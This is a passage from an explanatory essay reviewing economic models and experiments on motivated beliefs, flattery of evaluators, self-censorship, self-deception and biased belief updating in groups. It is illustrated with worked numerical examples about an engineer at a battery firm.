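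In Koh's experiment in *Shared Responsibilities for Inconvenient Information*, groups of three chose between options that paid them money and harmed an outsider. Individual members were as likely to find out about the harm as people deciding alone. Groups that shared the responsibility for finding out learned more than groups with assigned responsibility, and they chose less harmful options. But group members still chose more harmful options than people with full information, which is consistent with deliberate avoidance of the information.

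Ignorance fell in both experiments when members could tell each other what they had learned. Neither the scream experiment nor Bénabou's second version allows this, although at Marta's firm a single reader could tell all sixty people what the report said. But Reher and colleagues found that people were less inclined to look for themselves when others could inform them. Most of the sharing came from a few people who cared about the consequences for others, so a group that relies on them may learn nothing if they leave.

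## Reports shaped by what an evaluator already believes

In the cases so far, people mostly protected their own beliefs. But someone can also know the truth and report something else, because the person who rewards her will judge the report by what he already thinks. Her own belief may stay accurate, but everyone else gets worse information.

### Paying for agreement

Suppose Tomas, Marta's manager, asks her to test how long the battery will last. He can't check her tests, and nobody will know the true lifetime for years. But he has handled the prototypes and formed his own impression. If Marta tests carefully, her result should usually be close to his impression, because both depend on the same battery. So he pays her a bigger bonus the closer her report is to his impression.

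Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) examines this kind of subjective evaluation. Since the bonus rewards a match, Marta shades her report towards what she expects Tomas to think. This can happen even if he wants only the truth, because comparing her report with his own impression is his only way of getting her to do the work.

A simple example shows how far the report can move. Suppose the battery's life is measured in years above or below the industry average, and the true figure has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Marta's test result, w, is the true figure plus an error with variance 1. Tomas's impression is also the true figure plus an error with variance 1. Marta has a hint of his impression, h, from his remarks in meetings, and it equals his impression plus a further error with variance 1.

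To estimate the truth, she should weight each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Her test has a precision of 1, and the hint, which contains two errors, has a precision of 1/2. The industry average also counts as evidence, with a precision of 1 and a value of zero. Dividing by the total of 2.5 gives her best estimate of the truth:

0.4w + 0.2h

To guess Tomas's impression, she should rely more on the hint. The weights a on w and b on h that minimise the expected squared gap satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2, so the report that best matches him is

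0.2w + 0.6h

Suppose the tests suggest a battery life two years below average (w = −2), while Tomas seems to expect one year above average (h = 1). Marta's honest estimate is −0.6, about seven months below average, but she maximizes her expected bonus by reporting +0.2, slightly above average.

| What Marta does | Average squared gap from Tomas's impression | Average squared gap from the truth |
|---|---|---|
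| Tests, and reports her best estimate | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Tests, and reports what best matches him | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Skips the tests, and guesses his impression from the hint | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An engineer who runs the tests and reports the results honestly therefore earns less than one who runs no tests and repeats what the manager seems to think.

The hint causes this problem. If Marta had no idea what Tomas thought, her best guess at his impression would also be her best estimate of the truth, 0.5w, so the bonus would reward honesty. Testing would cut the expected gap from 2 to 1.5. With the hint, testing cuts it only from 0.67 to 0.60, so the same bonus gives her much less reason to test.

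A larger bonus would make her test more carefully but report less honestly. Suppose she dislikes misreporting, and her discomfort grows with the square of the distance between her report and her honest estimate. If this discomfort matters to her as much as the bonus does, she reports −0.2, the midpoint between her honest estimate and the flattering report. If the bonus doubles, she moves two-thirds of the way from her honest estimate to the flattering report. With no bonus, she would be honest but have no reason to run the tests. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that reports stay honest, and that the desire to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions.

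Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that monitoring supervisors' decisions can itself create yes men. They expect firms to respond to favouritism instead by tying pay less closely to performance and using bureaucratic rules.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that companies relying on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. Competition should favour firms that find a better way to check work. But if no firm can check it, they all face the same trade-off between effort and honesty, and the survivors will have yes men too.

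### When an opinion counts as evidence about the speaker

Listeners can also judge a speaker's loyalties by what she says. The economist Glenn Loury uses this idea to explain self-censorship in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994). He assumes that the members most faithful to a community's values also tend to be the ones who most want to stay in good standing, and that the community already shuns people who say offensive things. Anyone who says such a thing anyway is therefore more likely than average not to share the community's values.

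One of his cases is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. A person could oppose apartheid and still think sanctions would do more harm than good, as the veteran campaigner Helen Suzman did. But the South African government was the most visible proponent of the view that sanctions would hurt black South Africans, and few university administrators openly argued against selling.

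On a hypothetical campus of 100 people, 90 sincerely oppose apartheid and ten do not. Thirty of the 90, and all ten of the others, think that selling the shares is a mistake. If all 40 say so, a listener should think there is a 25% chance that any one of them doesn't oppose apartheid. If only five of the 30 and eight of the ten speak, the chance rises to 62%, which gives those five more reason to keep quiet. The listeners are reasoning correctly, and their suspicion becomes more accurate as more people censor themselves, but they hear only 13 of the 40 doubters.

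Loury compares this to bad money driving out good. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves to avoid being taken for extremists, so public debate can be more polarised than people's real views. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, he adds that apparent agreement may no longer be evidence of real agreement.

His book *Self-Censorship* urges people to take the risk of speaking anyway. In the example, if 20 of the 30 sincere doubters spoke, the chance that someone voicing doubt didn't oppose apartheid would fall to 29%. Speaking up is a strategic complement here, because each sincere doubter who speaks makes it safer for the next. However, the first few take most of the risk, and later speakers get much of the benefit.

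Loury's best-known case fits his theory less well. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech marking the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht, the 1938 Nazi pogrom. He had described how impressive Hitler's successes had seemed, speaking in the voice of an ordinary German of the time. Jenninger was a known opponent of Nazism, so listeners had little reason to revise their view of his loyalties. Loury acknowledges the misfit and suggests that some people wanted to punish Jenninger anyway, so that real neo-Nazis would not feel free to talk the same way. If so, a good reputation offers less protection than the theory implies.

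Under pressure, people may also say the opposite of what they think instead of staying silent. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference one does not hold because of how others would react to the real one. This misleads others more than silence does, because each person who falsely expresses support looks like another supporter.

Kuran's account also explains how public opinion can change suddenly. Suppose ten engineers all privately want to postpone a launch. One will object whatever the others do. Two will each object once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first engineer objects, and the other nine praise the plan. If one of the two who needed two objectors comes to need only one, she objects, and the rest follow in turn. The group goes from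 one objector to ten although nobody has changed their mind about the launch. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. The reasoning is hard to use for prediction because people who hide their preferences also hide how much support they would need before revealing them.

### Advisers who want what the listener wants

People can censor themselves without fearing that they will be shunned. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser who fully shares a decision maker's aims lies to him because she wants him to take her advice in future.

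Morris's example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policymaker this, he may suspect that she is racist and ignore her advice on other matters. In the model, an adviser has evidence about which of two equally likely states is true. An unbiased adviser wants the policymaker to make the best decision, while a biased one always pushes the decision in the same direction. The policymaker acts on the advice, later learns the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser and then consults her about something else.

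Suppose that the evidence is right 75% of the time and that the policymaker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is unbiased. If unbiased advisers always tell the truth and biased ones always advise against the policy, he should revise that 50% as follows:

| Advice | It proves right | It proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Against the policy | 43% | 20% |
| For the policy | 100% | 100% |

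An adviser who correctly warns against the policy loses some of the evaluator's trust, while one who wrongly supports it gains his complete trust. This gives an unbiased adviser a reason to support the policy whatever her evidence shows. With these numbers, she will still always tell the truth unless the next decision is more than about twelve times as important as this one.

Beyond that point she lies some of the time, which makes the problem worse. The policymaker can now infer less about the evidence from support for the policy, so a false endorsement distorts his decision less and harms her less. A warning also becomes more suspicious, because fewer unbiased advisers give one, and biased advisers start to avoid it too. Morris proves that if the next decision is important enough, the advice carries no information, because both kinds of adviser want to look unbiased and the policymaker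 can't tell them apart. His average squared error is then 0.25, compared with about 0.23 if unbiased advisers told the truth and biased ones always advised against the policy.

In Morris's model, an adviser's concern for her reputation destroys all the information in her advice only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. This concern can also help, because a biased adviser may restrain herself and the policymaker may learn whom to trust. The harm depends on everyone expecting bias in one known direction. If advisers were equally likely to be biased in either direction, an unbiased adviser could tell the truth in this simple two-state version, since neither answer would look more suspicious. Self-censorship of this kind should therefore be worst in groups that suspect their members of only one kind of bias.

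### Copying others to look competent

Managers may hide what they know to seem capable as well as loyal. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes copy one another's investments and ignore their own information because they care about their reputations in the job market. The explanation assumes that good managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who contradicts her peers looks less capable.

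For example, suppose that half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal about whether a boom or a slump is coming, and it is right 75% of the time. The others' signals are coin tosses. A boom and a slump are equally likely beforehand. One manager has invested, and a second manager's signal warns her not to. If employers think that she follows her own signal, the chance they assign to her being able will be:

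| Her choice | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Invests too | 64% | 50% |
| Refuses | 17% | 50% |

Her reputation stays at its starting level of 50% if she and the other manager are both wrong, or if she alone is right. It falls sharply if she alone is wrong. Since the two signals cancel out, she thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely. She therefore expects a reputation of 57% if she invests and 33% if she refuses, so she invests. Employers who foresee this learn nothing from her choice and leave her reputation at 50%, which is still better than the 33% she expects if she refuses.

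This manager's signal is lost completely, as Carol's was in the information cascade. But Carol adopted because it gave her the best chance of being right, while this manager copies even though the odds of a boom are only even. She would still copy, risking the firm's money, if the investment needed better than even odds to pay off.

The assumption that able managers see the same things may not be essential. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that managers in the same model will imitate each other without it, except in degenerate cases. The example above would be one of those cases. If able managers' signals were independent, employers would care only whether she was right, and at even odds she would gain nothing by copying. But if a boom were slightly more likely than a slump from the start, investing would be safer for her reputation, and she would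 copy again.

### Paying people to be rated truthful

These theories predict that rewarding people for being believed can make them less honest. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) tested this with 750 American social media users. Half were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and half were Republicans. Half of the participants were senders and the rest were receivers.

Receivers estimated the probability that each of two answers to a factual question was correct. One question asked whether undocumented immigrants in Texas committed violent felonies at a higher or lower rate than American citizens. Senders learned the correct answer and chose whether to send the true or the false one. They chose separately for each of eleven possible levels of the receiver's prior belief, from 0% to 100%, and sometimes knew the receiver's party. Receivers then rated how likely the message was to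 be true, and earned more for accurate ratings. Some senders earned more when receivers rated their messages as truthful, while others earned nothing from the ratings.

About 21% of the unrewarded senders' political messages were false. Rewarding senders for being rated truthful raised the share of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third. Without the incentive, 43% of senders never sent a false message, compared with 21% with it.

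Rewarded senders tailored their lies to the receiver's party. Among those with the same prior belief, a false answer was 7.1 percentage points more likely when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth suited it. For unrewarded senders, the difference was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that senders were flattering receivers out of kindness, or just because the questions were political.

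Rewarded senders also responded to the receiver's prior belief. Moving that belief from complete confidence in the truth to complete confidence in the false answer had an effect of about 25 points, which was larger than the effect of party. An unbiased evaluator can therefore still attract flattery, because if he sensibly uses what he already knows, he will rate a surprising truth lower than a familiar falsehood.

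The receivers knew whether their sender had this incentive, and had tried the sender's role in a practice round. Even so, their truthfulness ratings for rewarded and unrewarded senders differed by just 0.3 points. When the truth went against the receiver's party, the incentive made senders 10.7 points less truthful, but receivers lowered their ratings by only 1.1 points. Receivers did take the sender's party into account.

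Senders also overestimated how partisan receivers were. They expected receivers with no prior leaning to rate a message that suited their party 30 points higher than one that didn't. The actual gap was about 11 points, and some of that came from differences in prior beliefs. Some of the dishonesty therefore catered to a prejudice that receivers didn't have.

Thaler ran another experiment to check whether senders were responding to receivers' supposed bias or to receivers' opinions of senders. Receivers guessed a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then gave them one true and one false message about whether the answer was above or below their guess. An unbiased person would have no reason to trust one message more, but receivers tended to trust the one that suited their party. Senders chose one of the two messages, and some earned more if the receiver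 believed it. Those senders chose the false message 14.5 percentage points more often when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. Most senders were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party, and they used this information to choose more false messages.

This is good evidence that people shift what they say towards an evaluator's beliefs, at least among strangers discussing politics for small sums. Tomas and Marta, by contrast, will meet again, and he may find out if she misleads him. Thaler also rewarded a group of senders for being judged more truthful overall than a competitor. This had no significant effect on their honesty, though the estimate was imprecise. Judging people on their whole record may therefore do less harm than judging each statement separately.

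### When an evaluator can correct for flattery

If Tomas understands how Marta shades her reports, he can allow for some of the flattery, but not all of it, because he doesn't know exactly what she picked up from his remarks. In the example, his own impression leaves him with a variance of 0.5 about the truth. Her honest estimate would reduce this to 0.36. The flattering report reduces it only to 0.48, even if he knows exactly what weights she uses, so he gets a sixth of the benefit.

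He could remove it if he did know. Suppose he had told her in writing that he expected one extra year, and she knew nothing else about his opinion. From her report of +0.2 he could subtract 0.6 for the hint, then divide by 0.2 to recover her test result of −2. An opinion that a manager states openly is therefore easier to correct for than one he reveals unintentionally. But this works only if she reports a number. If she can only answer "fine" or "not fine", different test results will lead to the same answer, and he can't tell which she saw.

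The manager can also make a large error if he corrects for flattery when Marta is being honest. If she had honestly reported −0.6, the same calculation would make him think her tests had shown a battery life six years below average. A manager with both honest staff and flatterers has to guess who is flattering him.

In Morris's model, the policymaker makes the best possible allowance for his adviser's motives, so his decisions are right on average, but they still reflect less information. Thaler's receivers did not allow for the senders' motives this well, even though they knew how the senders were paid.

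Rewarding advisers for accuracy would change Morris's result, but this is possible only if someone eventually learns the truth. Even then, experts may hide how little they know. Backus and Little (2018) find that in their model, checking experts' answers against the facts is never enough to make them say "I don't know". Experts are willing to admit uncertainty if the listener can later find out whether anyone could have known the answer.

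Morris also notes that reputation could enforce honesty if the adviser could prove what her evidence was. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that proof doesn't always help, because listeners may wonder why she went looking for it. Suppose 10 of 50 unbiased researchers and 30 of 50 biased researchers obtain a certain result. If they all published it, 75% of those who published would be biased, compared with 33% of those who didn't. Researchers who care enough about looking unbiased will all keep quiet, even when both they and their audience would prefer the audience to act on the result. If unbiased researchers were more likely to have such evidence, silence would look suspicious, and concern for their reputation would encourage researchers to publish.

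In Orzach's model, researchers who care enough about their reputation will disclose everything if they must publicly choose what to publish before seeing the data, because refusing to commit would look like a sign of bias. A sponsor, journal or professional body must be able to enforce the commitment, since a researcher who could drop an awkward result later would still have the same reason to hide it.

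## Sincere beliefs shaped by persuasion and belonging

People whose rewards depend on others' beliefs may come to believe what they say, though Marta could also flatter her manager while privately believing her own test results. One reason, from Bénabou's model, is that the truth is harder to face when colleagues' mistakes will make the situation worse. Marta might also believe in the battery because this makes her more convincing, or because her colleagues believe in it and she wants to belong. These two motives could apply even if her colleagues' mistakes did her no harm.

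### Believing in order to persuade

Marta could tell Thursday's investor that the battery is sound while privately doubting it. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others, and he developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011. Unlike someone who believes her own story, a liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, and the effort may show, for example in slow answers.

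In this account, Marta's payoff comes from the investor's decision, so she should become overconfident when she has someone to convince. But in Bénabou's account, a person can be in denial without having anyone to convince.

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test. They told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in brief face-to-face meetings, that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. The other half, who would later play the employers, didn't yet know about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, and could win a prize that rewarded honest estimates. The correct average was 50%. People who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, and the others averaged 57.8%.

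Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time, and the result is no longer statistically significant if one very pessimistic person in the second group is excluded. But a repeat with 400 new participants found a larger gap, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4%.

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the researchers gave each persuader a hint about his result. The hint was wrong a quarter of the time, so some people became more confident than others purely by luck. Each persuader then met four employers and told them, in one sentence, how likely he was to be in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates of that likelihood by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after allowing for what the persuaders claimed, so employers seem to have responded to the persuaders' manner as well as their words.

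The experiment doesn't fully show that self-deception helps persuade employers, because the confidence that impressed them came from a lucky hint, and self-deception may not produce the same manner. If it does, an extra 4.2 points of confidence would have raised employers' estimates by only 1.3 points. The self-deception also cost a persuader only about one cent in expected prize money for accuracy. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for signs of anticipatory utility in their follow-up and found none, though a session of about an hour was a weak test of it, as in the Berlin experiment on limited liability.

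Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, examined how such beliefs form. About 600 online participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half of them wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards guessed their own score for a prize. The others guessed first. The essay writers guessed 23.2 on average and the others 22.5, although their actual scores were nearly the same, at 23.8 and 23.9. Both groups had underestimated themselves, and the persuaders were closer to the truth. (Both groups overestimated their rank among the participants, the persuaders by more.)

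Some participants could also pick ten questions and check whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for those about to guess their score. The essay writers had done just as well on the test as a whole, so the gap is not good evidence that they were looking for good news. It arose because the others picked unusually hard questions, perhaps to check the answers they were least sure of. A laboratory repeat with 100 students provides better evidence that persuaders look for good news. The questions they chose made their performance look 12 percentage points better than it was, and they overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the other students underestimated theirs by 1.6.

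More confident writers also seemed to impress reviewers more, but the calculation is valid only if the order of the tasks affected reviewers solely through the writers' confidence. People who had just tried to guess their score accurately may have written more cautious essays for reasons other than their confidence. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

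By contrast, Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, tested whether people are easier to fool when the deceiver flatters their abilities, and found no motivated beliefs. The study was about listeners, so it doesn't rule out self-deception by speakers. But it counts against the broader idea that people generally form flattering beliefs about themselves when they deal with others who have something to gain. People may be more careful when they know someone could be manipulating them.

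### Arguing for a side chosen by lot

Outside the laboratory, people usually argue for what they already believe. Debating competitions are an exception because organisers assign sides by lot. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, covering 19 topics. Debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate.

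One topic was whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the border-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. They could win money for accurate answers.

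| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help one side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that one side will win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |

Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did little to close these gaps. At the online tournaments, about four-fifths of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day. Debaters also divided money between charities, some of which supported one side's cause. The side a debater was on had no clear effect on these choices before the debate and a small effect afterwards.

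Bénabou's mechanism can't easily explain these results. A debater's future doesn't depend on what British people told a survey in 2018, so he has no reason to dread an inconvenient answer. He also doesn't gain from false beliefs about who will win debates in other rooms, except perhaps by sounding more confident in his own debate.

Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 left the gap in factual beliefs about the same. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but the drop could be due to chance. Compared with impartial adjudicators, debaters gave up about €2 in expected winnings on each question with a €50 prize. Debaters with above-median experience showed less than half the usual gap in factual beliefs, but were just as biased about which side would win.

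These effects are small. Their average across the three outcomes, including the charities, was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies of people arguing for an assigned side. To explain the difference, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may choose especially divisive topics.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a wish to persuade. Debaters prepare by collecting arguments for their own side, and may then forget that they searched only for those. This mistake would bias them even if being convinced gave them no advantage, and Schwardmann and colleagues find that it explains part of the effect. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side received higher scores, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, but this may be because they knew more good arguments for that side.

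### Fooling oneself without an audience

The wish to persuade may not be the usual reason people deceive themselves, even if it can distort beliefs. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth argues that it explains only some everyday cases. In one of his examples, a man playing a computer game at ten in the evening, with nobody to convince, tells himself that this isn't a natural stopping point and that losing half an hour of sleep won't matter. In another, a person who has plainly done something wrong invents excuses, although everyone would respond better to an apology, so his self-deception makes him less persuasive.

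Wentworth does allow for cases that fit, such as a man who is two hours late to pick up his partner because he was enjoying a conversation. Believing the delay was justified may help him in the argument that follows.

He suggests that people have an old, short-sighted way of judging plans and a newer one that looks further ahead. The older one favours whatever feels good soon and produces excuses that get past the newer one. In Bénabou and Tirole's account of willpower, by contrast, people deceive themselves to stick to their long-term plans. Both could happen. However, a commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket without any obvious immediate reward. For short-sighted judgment to explain this, the belief itself would have to be the reward, which brings the explanation close to anticipatory utility.

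Wentworth's examples are good evidence that persuasion isn't a complete explanation, though they don't show how common each kind of case is. Experimental evidence also supports a motive that needs no audience. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2024) varied how much a task seemed to matter to people's self-image. They found that people gave good news about their performance substantially more weight than bad news because they enjoyed thinking well of themselves. People who received more bad news also played down how much the task mattered.

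At Marta's firm, then, cancelling the investor's visit might not change what anyone believes.

### When disagreement itself is unpleasant

Marta may want to agree with her colleagues even when she doesn't need to convince anyone. *The Preference for Belief Consonance* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people value having others' beliefs match their own for its own sake. They can pursue this by changing their own minds, converting others, spending time with people who already agree with them or avoiding certain subjects.

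Marta's evidence implies a 57% chance of a fault, while her colleagues think the chance is 10%. Suppose she dislikes both departing from the evidence and disagreeing with her colleagues, and that each discomfort grows with the square of the gap. If the two discomforts matter equally to her, she will settle halfway, at about 34%. If her colleagues were instead 90% sure of a fault, she would settle at about 74%.

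A wish to agree with others can make someone too pessimistic, whereas in Bénabou's account people turn bad news into good but never the reverse. Beliefs shaped by this wish also spread when colleagues' optimism is useful, unlike denial under the MAD principle. But a wish to agree cannot explain why a fifth of participants in the scream experiment became less likely to wait for news as more of the others waited.

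### Beliefs that show loyalty

Some beliefs matter to a group because they distinguish its members from outsiders. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in such a group. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but he can lose friends if they disagree with it. He may therefore be better off believing whatever his friends believe, including things that frighten him.

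Kahan's account applies mainly to subjects on which groups have taken sides, which distinguishes it from a general dislike of disagreement. Marta's colleagues might not mind if she disagreed with them about the weather. But if engineers and salespeople were fighting over the battery, she might start to judge test results by which side they helped, even if she had a job offer elsewhere and would lose nothing when the firm collapsed.

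*The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby, 2020) argues that false beliefs can help a group in conflicts with other groups. A frightening rumour about an enemy may focus members' attention on the same threat and rouse them to fight. Repeating it can also show commitment to the group.

Repeating a falsehood can show commitment better than repeating a fact when loyal members are more willing than others to do it. Suppose 60 of a movement's 100 members are loyal. If all 100 agree with something obviously true, their agreement doesn't help anyone tell who is loyal. But if 30 of the loyal members and only two of the others are willing to repeat a far-fetched claim, there is a 94% chance that someone who repeats it is loyal.

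Petersen and colleagues contrast falsehoods shared within a group with bluffing between opponents. Rival stags judge each other's size partly by the loudness of their roars, so a stag gains by sounding bigger than he is. If bluffing became too common, his rivals would do better to ignore roars. The same limit should apply to overconfidence in job interviews and sales pitches. A falsehood shared within a group faces less resistance because both the person who spreads it and the person who accepts it may benefit.

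However, a loyal member could repeat the rumour without believing it. Loyalty explains sincere belief only if pretending is hard or other members can detect it. In that case, the explanation relies on von Hippel and Trivers's argument. As with fear of a manager, private decisions would help distinguish sincere belief from pretence. Petersen and colleagues present their ideas as hypotheses, without claiming firm evidence.

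The four accounts give Marta different reasons to believe in the battery, so different changes at the firm should weaken her belief.

| Account | What she gains from the belief | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bénabou's denial | Less dread of her own losses | Colleagues who stop adding to those losses |
| Persuasion | A more convincing pitch | Having nobody to convince |
| Belief consonance | Less disagreement | Colleagues who share her doubts |
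| Identity protection | Standing in her group | The battery no longer dividing one group from another |

### Motives or different starting beliefs?

Motivated beliefs are hard to recognise because people with different starting beliefs can honestly disagree about the same evidence. For example, Kahan and colleagues found that people with opposing opinions on climate change consider a scientist an expert only when the scientist supports their view. Perfect reasoners could show a similar pattern, even though it looks like bias.

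Suppose one person is 90% sure human activity is warming the planet, and another is 90% sure it isn't. Both think there is a 50% chance that a certain scientist is a real expert. Real experts are right about such questions 90% of the time, and the rest are right half the time. If the scientist says that human activity is warming the planet, then by Bayes' rule the first person should raise the chance that the scientist is an expert to 62%, and the second should lower it to 26%. Neither wants to reach a particular answer. Each is judging the scientist by what they already believe, just as someone might distrust a thermometer that showed 40 degrees in a snowstorm.

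Their starting beliefs might come from years of motivated reasoning, but their reaction to the scientist can't show this. The question is also harder to settle because most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words, as Rigoli (2026) observes in *Bayes or Pascal?*, and verbal theories rarely specify how far a belief should move. Rigoli proposes a computational model instead.

When debaters are randomly assigned to sides, the two sides start with the same beliefs on average, so a gap that opens during preparation can't come from their starting beliefs. But researchers can't use this method to study Democrats or people who have spent ten years at a battery firm, because they can't randomly assign people to those groups.

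*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) avoids the need for lots by using the kind of guessing task that Thaler also used with senders and receivers. Participants again guess a quantity, such as the percentage of children with a certain leukaemia who survive for five years, by choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the answer is higher or lower than their guess. The message comes from one of two equally likely sources, one always right and the other always wrong.

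Whatever a participant believed beforehand, each message should seem 50% likely to be true to him, so his starting beliefs can't explain why he trusts one more than the other.

In experiments with more than 1,500 people, Thaler compared three kinds of welcome message.

| Kind of message | Extra trust compared with the opposite message |
|---|---|
| Supports the participant's political party | 5.3 points |
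| Says the participant did better than expected | 8.5 points |
| Good news about the world, such as higher survival rates | −0.2 points |

The last figure is precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as those for politics and performance. People whose first guesses were hopeful treated the messages much like people whose first guesses were gloomy, so the figure isn't the result of optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out. In a separate survey, most people expected all three kinds of message to make people happier, but expected only those about politics and performance to bias anyone's judgement.

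Thaler concludes that people don't distort the evidence for a belief just because holding it would make them happier. The results for party and performance fit explanations based on loyalty, persuasion and self-image, but this method can't separate those motives. A person might trust news that favours his party because he wants to win arguments, wants to keep his friends or likes being right.

The result is weaker evidence against Bénabou's model than it first appears, because strangers' survival rates don't affect a participant's own future, while the people in the model fear for their own jobs and savings. Experiments in which people's own money depends on the answer are a better comparison. Mayraz's buyers and sellers made biased price predictions, but Thaler cites a study by Barron which suggests that a financial stake may not be enough to produce motivated reasoning. Eil and Rao found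 that people adjust their beliefs too little to bad news about themselves, but Soldà and colleagues note that some later studies failed to replicate this or found the opposite.

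## Experiments on sharing good and bad news in groups

Asymmetric updating is economists' term for giving good news more weight than equally reliable bad news. A person who does this will become overconfident even if she hears as much bad news as good. Suppose Marta takes an aptitude test and thinks there is a 60% chance that she scored in the top half of the firm. She then gets hints about her result that are right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a good hint should raise her estimate to 82% and a bad one should lower it to 33%, so one of each should leave it at 60%. If it takes two bad hints to lower her estimate as much as one should, one good hint and one bad one will leave it at 72%.

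Eil and Rao, and Möbius and colleagues, found this kind of bias in people's beliefs about their own IQ. If most people share it, a group is too optimistic even before its members talk to each other.

### Do people underreact to bad news about themselves?

Later research has mostly not supported these early findings. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, list three studies that found asymmetric updating (those two and one by Grossman and Owens) and six that either found none or found the same asymmetry when participants had no reason to prefer either answer. If the asymmetry also appears when people have no preferred answer, a wish to think well of themselves can't be the reason for it. Oprea and Yuksel also cite a study by Kuhnen in which people who faced financial losses reacted more strongly to bad results than to good ones and became too pessimistic.

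Some of the six studies are weaker evidence than others. Cacault and Grieder point out in *How Group Identification Distorts Beliefs* (2019) that Barron and Gotthard-Real asked about money, which may not affect anyone's self-image. But Coutts, in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), and two other teams also found no such bias in beliefs about cognitive skills. Cavalan and colleagues (2023) then repeated and extended Grossman and Owens's experiment and found no evidence of biased updating in people's beliefs about their absolute performance.

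The evidence no longer supports a general tendency to underreact to bad news at the moment it arrives, at least when people know how reliable it is. But counting studies is a crude way to settle the question, and Drobner and Goerg's experiment on self-image did find the bias, so it may appear when the subject matters enough to people.

Bénabou's theory is compatible with this, because the people in his model understand bad news when they receive it but forget it before they have to act. Zimmermann's participants suppressed negative feedback in roughly this way, and Oprea and Yuksel cite work by Huffman and colleagues that connects lasting overconfidence with selective recall of repeated feedback. An experiment that measures beliefs a few seconds after each hint would miss this kind of denial.

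### Learning more from optimists than from pessimists

People may interpret a test result without bias but still be biased in how they interpret one another's opinions. Oprea and Yuksel looked for this in an experiment with 220 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the main version, 100 participants took a ten-question IQ test. Each then used a slider to show how likely they thought they were to have scored in the top half of their 20-person session. They could move the slider at any time for three minutes, and their chance of winning $10 depended on how accurate it was at one second the computer picked at random.

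For the first 44 seconds, each participant saw only his own slider. Before seeing anyone else's estimate, people in the bottom half put their chance of being in the top half at 59% on average, and people in the top half put it at 74%. The computer then showed each participant the slider of someone from the same half, and the two could watch each other's estimates change. Because they were in the same half, each person's estimate was evidence about the other's result.

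| Change in the 45 seconds after seeing the other slider | Bottom half | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| The more pessimistic member of each pair | +17 points | +9 points |
| The more optimistic member of each pair | No significant fall | No significant fall |

If one person starts at 40% and the other at 80%, and each weights both views equally, both end up at 60% and their average stays the same. If only the pessimist moves, the average rises. In the experiment, the average rose most in the bottom half, where any increase took people further from the truth and lowered their expected winnings. Partners still disagreed by 14 points, half the original gap.

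Beliefs didn't drift upwards in either of two comparison groups of 60 people. People in one group never saw another slider. People in the other group saw one, but the computer had assigned them to categories at random, so the categories didn't reflect intelligence. It is therefore unlikely that time alone or simple copying caused the rise.

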